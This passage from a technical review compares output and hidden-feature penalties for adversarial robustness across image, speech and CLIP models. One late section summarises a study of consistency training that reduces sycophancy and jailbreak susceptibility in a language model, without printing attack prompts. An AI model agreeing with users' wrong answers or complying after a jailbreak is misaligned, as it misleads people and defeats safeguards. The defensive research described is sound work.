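A convincing test would compare an ordinary network with networks trained by VAT, MAT and standard adversarial training, all with the same architecture, using AutoAttack at limits stated in pixel units. MAT may do worse in such a test than it could, because Zhang and colleagues trained it at small radii. On MNIST, the standard limit of 0.3 per pixel allows a perturbation of length 8.4, about four times MAT's radius of 2. The test should therefore include networks trained at larger radii, as well as attacks small enough to match the original training.

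If the network works on whitened images, the attacker should still perturb the original pixels and compute gradients through the whitening step. If accuracy doesn't fall to about zero once the perturbation limit is large enough to replace the whole image, the attack isn't working.

### Smoothing the output under a strong attack

VAT has the same problem as MAT, since it takes one step and its users choose the radius for clean accuracy. But smoothing the output can produce real robustness when training uses a better search for the perturbation. The clearest evidence in Mosbach and colleagues' experiments comes from the network trained with adversarial logit pairing and a classification loss on clean images only. Its training objective, like VAT's, combines an ordinary loss at x with a penalty on how much the output changes at x + r, but it measures the change with a squared error and finds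 r with a multi-step attack that uses the labels.

On MNIST, this network kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 88.0% for training on perturbed images alone and 0.0% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 it had the highest accuracy of the methods tested, but this was only 10.7% because the perturbation limit was so large. TRADES, which uses VAT's KL penalty with a multi-step search, is also about as robust as standard adversarial training. VAT's weakness as a defence is therefore probably its search rather than its penalty.

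The same could be true of M. A multi-step search that maximises L + M would take several times as much computation as MAT's search, but it would fairly test whether a penalty on hidden features can improve robustness.

### Robust accuracy in recent work

Recent improvements in robust accuracy are often small under strong attacks. Liu and Ojha's 2025 method scored 57.46% under a 10-step attack on CIFAR-10, about four points more than standard adversarial training. Under the stronger AutoAttack, even their best version led by less than one point. These figures are for a fairly small network, so they are useful for comparing training methods but are not records for the dataset.

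Neither of these methods has an explicit penalty on hidden features, so a network can reach this level of robustness without one. Its features may still be stable, because training the output labels to resist perturbations also changes the layers below.

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that a robust network should let its features change with the perturbation, as long as the label stays the same. Their idea came from an experiment on CIFAR-10 with images so close to the decision boundary that an attack a tenth of the usual size could make the network misclassify them. Reducing the training perturbations for these images hardly affected robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Doing the same for the other images made the network much less robust.

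They define their goal, "robust alignment", as features that move in proportion to the perturbation. If $h_k(x)$ is the output of layer k, then for every layer and every μ between 0 and 1,

$$h_k(x+\mu r)-h_k(x)=\mu\,\big[h_k(x+r)-h_k(x)\big]$$

This doesn't strictly conflict with MAT, because features that never move also satisfy the equation, with zero on both sides. But the two approaches differ in what they encourage, because M pulls features back wherever they move, including near the boundary, where Wang and colleagues think the movement carries useful information.

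Their experiment is only indirect evidence against M, because it varied the size of the training perturbations and didn't penalise or measure feature movement. Their proposed regulariser also acts on predictions instead of hidden features. It trains the network so that its prediction for a weighted average of two perturbed images matches the same weighted average of its predictions for the clean ones. But their results suggest a useful variant of MAT that gives M less weight for images close to the boundary.

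## Other methods that penalise or perturb hidden features

MAT and related methods differ in what they perturb and where they measure the resulting change. VAT perturbs the input and measures the change in the output distribution. MAT also perturbs the input, but measures the change in both the features and the output. Other methods measure the change only in the features, and some perturb the hidden code of a separate model that generates images.

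| Perturbation applied to | Output measured | Features measured | Both measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | VAT, tangent-normal regularisation | smooth encoders, FARE, activation consistency training | MAT, latent Jacobian regularisation |
| Code of a generative model | latent-space VAT | none | none |

A few methods only partly fit this category. Tangent-normal regularisation adds its perturbation to the pixels but takes the direction from a generative model. Feature scattering, discussed in the previous section, uses features only to choose the perturbation.

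### Random noise as a forerunner

Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, penalised changes in hidden features before VAT existed. They perturb the network itself, for example with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. Their penalty, pseudo-ensemble agreement, compares the layers with and without this noise:

$$\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_\xi\sum_i\lambda_i V_i\big(h_i(x),\,h_i(x;\xi)\big)$$

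Here ξ is the noise, $h_i(x)$ holds the activations of layer i, $V_i$ measures how far they move, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight. The sum can include the output layer, so one formula covers both features and predictions. The method matched dropout's accuracy with full labels and achieved some of the best results of its time with few labels.

Stability training instead adds random noise to the image. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, minimise

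$$\ell(x)+\alpha\,D\big(f(x),\,f(x+r)\big)$$

where ℓ is the task loss on the clean image and r is Gaussian noise. For tasks that compare images, such as finding near-duplicates, f(x) is a feature vector and D is a Euclidean distance. For classification, f(x) is the output distribution and D is a cross-entropy, which differs from VAT's KL divergence only by the entropy of the clean prediction. The method made both kinds of network more reliable on images degraded by compression, among other distortions. Zheng and colleagues thus measure the change in whichever vector the application uses, which seems a sensible rule.

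The gap between random and adversarial training could be smaller for a feature penalty than for a label penalty. On CIFAR-10, the label penalty L responds to at most nine of the 3,072 input directions, and the feature penalty M to at most 128. If each penalty responded equally to all its directions, a random perturbation would produce on average 1/341 of the worst-case L but 1/24 of the worst-case M. Real networks, however, respond much more strongly in some directions than in others.

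### Encoders that output a distribution

A variational autoencoder (VAE) avoids MAT's difficulty of turning a feature vector into a distribution, because its encoder maps an image to a Gaussian distribution over codes, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry. Its decoder turns a code back into an image. The KL divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula, so computing it requires no Gaussian mixture, class labels or running averages. But the divergence depends heavily on σ. If the mean of one entry moves by 0.5 and σ stays the same, the divergence is 0.125 for σ = 1 and 12.5 for σ = 0.1. An encoder can therefore reduce the penalty by making its distributions wider, although this also makes the image harder to reconstruct.

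Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, train a VAE so that an image and its perturbed copy have similar code distributions. For certain settings, their penalty is a Wasserstein distance with an added entropy term. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For one entry that changes from (μ, σ) to (μ′, σ′), its square without the entropy term is

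$$(\mu-\mu')^2+(\sigma-\sigma')^2$$

This gives 0.25 in both examples, so widening both distributions equally doesn't help. The penalty has no label term, because the encoder trains without labels. Cemgil and colleagues report that classifiers later trained on these codes were significantly more accurate under attack.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, use a different penalty, despite the similar name. They fine-tune the encoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and leave its decoder unchanged. A ten-step attack looks for the perturbation that most damages the reconstruction, and training then minimises

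$$d\big(\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x+r)),\,x\big)+\alpha\Big[\|\mu-\mu_0\|_2^2+\|\log\sigma^2-\log\sigma_0^2\|_2^2\Big]$$

where d combines squared pixel error with a measure of perceptual difference. The second term compares the clean image's code with the one the original encoder gives it. The penalty under attack therefore applies to the decoded image, while the penalty on the code applies only to clean images. Any smoothing of the code under attack is indirect.

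The method made image editing much more resistant to perturbation. Lee and colleagues compared edits of clean images with edits of images that had been perturbed by PhotoGuard, a tool for preventing unauthorised editing. The Fréchet inception distance between the two sets of edits, which is lower when their statistics are more similar, fell from 221.1 with the original encoder to 68.4 with the new one. The new encoder therefore also undoes much of the protection that PhotoGuard gives.

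Robustness didn't require a loss of quality on clean images. On photographs from the COCO collection, the reconstruction distance fell from 8.79 to 7.92, although the perceptual difference rose slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15. Removing the penalty on the clean code raised the reconstruction distance to 15.46. The original decoder works only on codes like those it was trained on, so keeping the features in place matters even for clean images.

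The direct evidence for a smoother code is weaker. Lee and colleagues plotted how far the code moved as they perturbed an image along two random directions, and the new encoder's surface looked smoother. But they normalised the values before comparing the two encoders, so the plot compares the shapes of the surfaces and doesn't show which code moved further.

### Keeping CLIP's features in place

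The CLIP model maps images and text to vectors in the same space. It classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with vectors for the possible class names. Users can supply new class names at any time, so anyone training the image encoder with an output penalty may have to guess which labels it will need to support.

FARE avoids the guess by penalising only the features. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the image encoder h to minimise

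$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|h(x+r)-h_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $h_0$ is the original encoder, which stays fixed. The distance is an ordinary squared Euclidean distance, and the loss has neither labels nor an output term. Comparing with $h_0$ also keeps the new features compatible with models built on CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues put the new encoder into existing models that answer questions about images, without retraining those models, and made them much more robust to attack.

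Small movements of CLIP's features can still change its predicted class. CLIP scores each class by the cosine similarity between the image and text vectors, divided by a temperature of about 0.01. If two text vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, they are 0.63 apart. Moving the normalised image vector by 0.02 can then change the difference between the two scores by up to 0.63 × 0.02/0.01, or about 1.3. That is enough to change which class is predicted when the two probabilities are 75% and 25%. As in the earlier bounds on L, the effect of moving the features depends on the weights that turn them into scores.

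In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) added random noise to clean and attacked images and measured how far the features of FARE and ordinary CLIP models moved. In ordinary CLIP, weak noise moved the features of attacked images slightly less than those of clean ones, but strong noise moved them much more. Neither FARE nor DeltaCLIP-L, a model adversarially trained on a much larger dataset, showed a meaningful difference between clean and attacked images.

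Malik and colleagues suggest that attacks push ordinary CLIP's features into small, fragile regions away from those that normal images occupy, and that adversarial training removes these regions. Their results fit that explanation, but their test measures the effect of noise after the attack, so it doesn't show how far the attack moved the features, which is the distance FARE penalises.

Stable features also don't guarantee correct answers. On eight image datasets that require fine distinctions, such as between aircraft models or between flower species, FARE averaged 25.86% accuracy under attack, compared with 49.86% for DeltaCLIP-L. The different amounts of training data may explain the gap, so it isn't evidence against feature penalties.

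For comparison, ordinary CLIP had 76.1% accuracy on clean images and 0.01% under attack. When Malik and colleagues added strong random noise to the attacked images, CLIP's accuracy on them rose to 60.5% without any training. The attacker in this test didn't know that noise would be added, so the result doesn't show that noise is a better defence than FARE.

### Latent Jacobian regularisation in speech recognition

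The speech recognition work of Nafez and colleagues compares a feature penalty with an output loss more directly. Their loss for a recording x with transcript y is

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda_1\,\ell(x+r,y)+\frac{\lambda_2}{d}\big\|h(x+r)-h_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where d is the number of features. They set $\lambda_1=4$ and $\lambda_2=2.5$. The last term, latent Jacobian regularisation, has the same form as FARE's loss. But FARE looks for the perturbation that moves the features most, whereas Nafez and colleagues look for one that damages the transcript. They use gradients from the public model for half of the perturbations on average, and a mixture of gradients from the public and fine-tuned models for the rest.

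Because the target is $h_0(x)$ instead of h(x), the penalty also responds to changes in the clean features during fine-tuning:

$$h(x+r)-h_0(x)=\big[h(x+r)-h(x)\big]+\big[h(x)-h_0(x)\big]$$

For example, suppose the original model gives a feature the value 1.0 on a clean recording, and the fine-tuned model gives 1.3 on the clean recording and 1.1 on the perturbed one. A penalty like M would pull 1.1 up towards 1.3, but this penalty pulls it down towards 1.0, away from the current clean value. Nafez and colleagues report that the fixed target nevertheless gave better robustness.

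They also measured, to first order, how far a perturbation moves the features with and without the penalty. The table shows the factor by which the squared movement fell (second column) alongside the improvement in word error rate on attacked recordings.

| Model and language | Fall in squared feature movement | Fall in word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper Medium, Polish | 3.0 times | 4.2 points |
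| Whisper Medium, Portuguese | 3.5 times | 4.3 points |
| wav2vec 2.0, Polish | 9.5 times | 1.7 points |
| wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese | 5.8 times | 1.8 points |
| MMS, Polish | 1.8 times | 2.0 points |
| MMS, Portuguese | 2.2 times | 2.1 points |

The penalty makes the features more stable, but the amount of smoothing doesn't predict how much the transcripts improve. Wav2vec 2.0 had the largest reductions in feature movement but the smallest improvements in its transcripts. This may be because much of the movement the penalty removed had little effect on the words. The comparison includes only three models, so other differences between them could also explain the result.

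(All twelve published values for squared movement are squares of whole numbers. They are therefore probably squared averages and not averages of squares, as their label has it. This should make little difference to the ratios.)

The choice of perturbation mattered more than the feature penalty. For Whisper Medium in Polish, adversarial fine-tuning against the model's own gradients gave a word error rate of 44.0% on recordings attacked through the public model. Using perturbations from the public model instead, with no feature penalty, reduced this to 22.4%. The full method's error rate was 24.2%, which rose to 28.4% when Nafez and colleagues removed the feature penalty.

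The simpler method did at least as well as the full one against this attack in all nine combinations of model and language. The full method's advantage is against an attacker who trains a substitute model with the same defence. Against that attacker, its error rate for Whisper Medium in Polish was 44.1%, compared with 57.6% for the simpler method. Mixed gradients probably account for most of that gain, since Nafez and colleagues found that the feature penalty gave only limited protection against this attacker when they used perturbations from the public model alone.

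### Latent-space VAT

Osada, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training*, leave VAT's output penalty in place and change the perturbation. They first train a generative model with an encoder and a decoder, then hold it fixed while they train the classifier. With one power iteration, the penalty for an image x works as follows:

1. Encode the image as c = Enc(x), and draw a random unit vector d of the same size as c.
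2. Decode c + ξd, where ξ is tiny, and compute the KL divergence between the classifier's predictions for x and for the decoded image.
3. Backpropagate this divergence to d, and rescale the gradient to length ε. This is the perturbation r.
4. Decode c + r, and penalise the KL divergence between the predictions for x and for this new image.

After training, the classifier works alone.

Osada and colleagues tried two generative models. The VAE compresses each image into 128 numbers and loses some detail. Glow is an invertible network whose code has as many numbers as the image, so it can recover the image exactly.

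Osada and colleagues argue that VAT is limited because it can search only very close to the original image. VAT's derivation assumes a small step, but the radius that worked best on CIFAR-10 was large enough to almost destroy the image. The kind of change is probably a more important difference between the methods than its size. In their pictures, VAT's perturbed images have artefacts, while the decoded images look realistic, though the VAE's are blurred on CIFAR-10.

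To second order, the new penalty is

$$\tfrac12\,r^\top G^\top H\,G\,r$$

where H is VAT's Hessian and G holds the derivatives of the decoded image with respect to the code. (This assumes that decoding an unperturbed code returns the original image.) For example, suppose images have two values, $x_1=3c_1$ and $x_2=0.1c_2$, and the classifier depends on $x_1+x_2$. VAT changes both values equally. A step of length 1 in the code changes $x_1$ by about 3 and $x_2$ by only 0.003. The search in code space thus favours directions in which real images vary a lot.

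VAT on whitened images is already a simple version of this. If the decoder is linear and the codes have variance 1 in every direction, a ball of radius ε in code space produces the same set of image perturbations as a ball of radius ε in whitened space. Glow extends the idea to nonlinear changes that can depend on the image.

The table gives the test errors that Osada and colleagues report.

| Data and labels | VAT | Latent-space VAT, VAE | Latent-space VAT, Glow |
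|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 1,000 | 5.77% | 4.44% | 4.20% |
| SVHN, 1,000, augmented | 5.42% | 4.20% | 3.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 16.92% | 13.90% | 9.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000, augmented | 11.36% | 14.64% | 7.34% |
| CIFAR-10, all | 8.18% | 8.05% | 5.24% |
| CIFAR-10, all, augmented | 5.81% | 6.54% | 3.94% |

The 16.92% for VAT makes the improvement look too large, because Osada and colleagues ran VAT's code without whitening. The published 14.87% that they also list is for a smaller network. Compared with the corrected 14.18% for the network they used, Glow's lead falls from 7.0 points to 4.2. This is still about three times MAT's lead over the same VAT result, and the standard deviations are below 0.4 points.

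Glow's advantage on SVHN depends on the baseline, because VAT with entropy minimisation does practically as well, with or without augmentation. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Glow still leads that version of VAT by 3.2 points, both with and without augmentation.

### Why the VAE version fails on CIFAR-10

Latent-space VAT with a VAE did worse than ordinary VAT on CIFAR-10 when augmentation was used. Osada and colleagues attribute this to blurred reconstructions. The VAE blurs CIFAR-10 images even without a perturbation and reconstructs them less accurately than SVHN images.

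The blur also changes the search for the adversarial perturbation. Ordinary VAT needs power iteration because its gradient is zero at r = 0. With a VAE, the image at r = 0 is already a blurred copy of x, so its prediction can differ from the prediction for x, and the gradient is usually not zero. Moving by a tiny ξ barely changes that gradient, so the procedure amounts to a single ordinary gradient step instead of power iteration.

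Even with no perturbation, the penalty asks the classifier to give the blurred copy the same prediction as the original. This can waste capacity or discourage the classifier from using fine detail. Adding only the change in the decoded image to the original would avoid the problem:

$$x'=x+\mathrm{Dec}(c+r)-\mathrm{Dec}(c)$$

When r = 0, this equals x even if the reconstruction is poor. Osada and colleagues didn't test this version, but tangent-normal regularisation uses the same subtraction.

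### Tangent-normal regularisation

In *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, Yu, Wu and colleagues assume that images lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A good classifier's output should change slowly along this surface and ignore noise that pushes an image off it. They therefore penalise changes in the output under two perturbations, one along the surface and one perpendicular to it.

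For example, suppose two classes lie on rings of radius 1 and 0.9. A perturbation of length 0.1 that points inwards from the outer ring reaches the other class, so VAT would penalise the correct boundary. A perturbation of the same length tangent to the ring ends at a radius of about 1.005, still close to its own class.

Yu and colleagues tested a similar problem with 3,000 unlabelled points and three labelled points on each ring. VAT misclassified 23.8% of points. Their method made no errors when they gave it the true surface and added entropy minimisation. When a simple autoencoder estimated the surface instead, the error was 12.45%, so the method depends on how well the generative model fits.

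The directions along the surface at an image are the combinations Gη, where η is a small change in the code. The first perturbation solves

$$\max_\eta\ \tfrac12\,\eta^\top G^\top H\,G\,\eta\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|G\eta\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

Latent-space VAT limits the length of the change in the code, but here the limit applies to the change in the image. Power iteration therefore needs an extra step:

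$$v=G^\top H\,G\,\eta,\qquad \text{solve } G^\top G\,\mu=v,\qquad \eta\leftarrow\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|_2}$$

Yu and colleagues solve the middle equation approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products with $G^\top G$. Each product takes two backward passes. With one power iteration and four conjugate-gradient steps, a full update would take roughly 15 backward passes, compared with three for VAT.

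The second perturbation should be perpendicular to the whole surface, but that condition is expensive to enforce. Yu and colleagues instead only discourage the search from repeating the first perturbation, $r_1$:

$$\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \tfrac12\,r^\top H r-\lambda\,(r_1^\top r)^2$$

The result can therefore still lie along the surface, in a different direction from $r_1$, which makes "normal" a loose name for it. The training loss adds the two KL penalties and an entropy minimisation term to the classification loss.

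The results below are for the larger network without augmentation, with a VAE supplying the surface. Every method includes entropy minimisation.

| Method | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| VAT | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| Tangent penalty only | 5.62% | 13.87% |
| Normal penalty only | 4.05% | 15.91% |
| Both penalties | 3.80% | 12.06% |

With augmentation, the combined method had an error of 3.74% on SVHN, compared with 3.86% for VAT, and 8.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.55% for VAT. Only VAT used whitened CIFAR-10 images. Judging by Osada and colleagues' rerun, whitening probably helped VAT, so the comparison may understate the combined method's improvement on CIFAR-10.

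The tangent penalty alone was worse than VAT on both datasets, which is evidence against the idea that smoothing along the surface is enough. However, it was slightly better on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. With 100 labels, its error was 26.45%, compared with 27.69% for VAT. The normal penalty alone had an error of 27.83%. Combining the two penalties worked better than using either alone, with an error of 23.35%.

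But the combined method also penalises two directions per image, while VAT penalises one. Yu and colleagues didn't compare it with a version of VAT that penalises the two strongest perpendicular directions. That control would show how much the surface itself contributes.

Yu and colleagues' method works well with a VAE on CIFAR-10, where latent-space VAT performs poorly. With augmentation, its error is 8.85%, compared with 14.64% for latent-space VAT. Part of the difference may come from entropy minimisation, which Osada and colleagues didn't use. But much of it is probably because Yu and colleagues add their perturbation to the original image, so the classifier doesn't have to match a blurred reconstruction.

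### What "latent" and "manifold" mean

MAT's latent representation is the classifier's last hidden layer, which changes throughout training. In latent-space VAT, the latent code comes from a separate model that has already been trained without labels. Training the classifier therefore can't shrink distances in this code.

Another difference is that MAT allows a fixed change in the image and penalises the distance that the features move, whereas latent-space VAT allows a fixed distance in the code and penalises the change in the prediction.

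In a simple linear case, the two distances are almost the same. If z = Ax with A invertible, and images of each class have covariance S, the earlier derivation gave $M=\tfrac12r^\top S^{-1}r$, where r is the change in the image. If a linear generative model gives images covariance S, latent-space VAT allows every r with $r^\top S^{-1}r\le\varepsilon^2$. MAT would then penalise the very quantity that latent-space VAT holds within a limit. (S describes a single class in the first case and all the images in the second.)

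Yu and colleagues also use "manifold" differently, to mean the surface near which images lie rather than MAT's set of Gaussian mixtures. Better results from following the image surface are therefore not evidence for MAT's feature penalty. Latent-space VAT and tangent-normal regularisation both measure only the output, and their published tests cover clean accuracy, not resistance to attack.

### Output and activation consistency in language models

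*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares feature and output penalties in language models. The penalties are meant to make a model respond the same way when someone adds irrelevant text to a prompt. The text might state the user's opinion, which can make the model agree with a wrong answer, or be a jailbreak, which tries to make the model comply with a harmful request.

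The output method trains the model to give the altered prompt the same response that it gave to the original. Activation consistency training instead penalises the squared distance between hidden activations for the two prompts:

$$\sum_{k,t}\big\|h_{k,t}(x')-h_{k,t}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here x′ is the altered prompt, k is the layer and t is a position in the text that the two prompts share. The activations for the original prompt are a fixed target, and the loss has no output term.

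Matching the features and training on the responses both made Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, less sensitive to the added text. The two methods reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, about equally well, but training on the responses worked better against jailbreaks.

One possible reason is that the activation penalty applies to the prompt, while the output method trains every word of the response. The small changes in activation that remain after training may also be the ones that determine whether the model refuses. The response couldn't change if the activations matched exactly wherever it depends on them, but training only makes them closer, and a small remaining difference can still change the output.

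The changes to the prompt can add whole sentences, and training uses a prepared set of them instead of searching for the worst one. They aren't small adversarial perturbations, so we can't predict from this experiment what M would do within a small radius around an image. The experiment also compares the two penalties as alternatives, so it doesn't show whether adding a feature penalty to an output penalty would help.

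### When a feature penalty adds to an output penalty

The case for feature smoothness is strongest when the features will be used later, and FARE and the Stable Diffusion encoder are practical examples. A penalty that keeps features close to those of an existing model also preserves compatibility, which MAT's penalty is not designed to do.

The speech experiments are the best evidence that a feature penalty can still help when the correct output is known. The penalty improved robustness even though the model was already training on correct transcripts of perturbed recordings. But a transcript is a long and complicated output, and the same experiments show no simple relation between more stable features and fewer errors, so it would be risky to assume a similar gain for a ten-label classifier.

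For image classification with few labels, changing the perturbation has produced larger gains than MAT's feature penalty. Latent-space VAT with Glow, which does not penalise the classifier's hidden features, reduces the corrected VAT error on CIFAR-10 by 4.2 points, compared with at most 1.3 for MAT. However, it requires a separate generative model.

The two changes could also work together. None of the methods here perturbs a generative model's code and measures how far the classifier's features move. An experiment could compare ordinary and code-space perturbations, training a classifier on each with L alone and with L + M. If M helped only with ordinary perturbations, it would probably be compensating for a poor choice of direction. If it also helped with code-space perturbations, which change the image realistically, that would be much better evidence that smooth features are useful in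 themselves.
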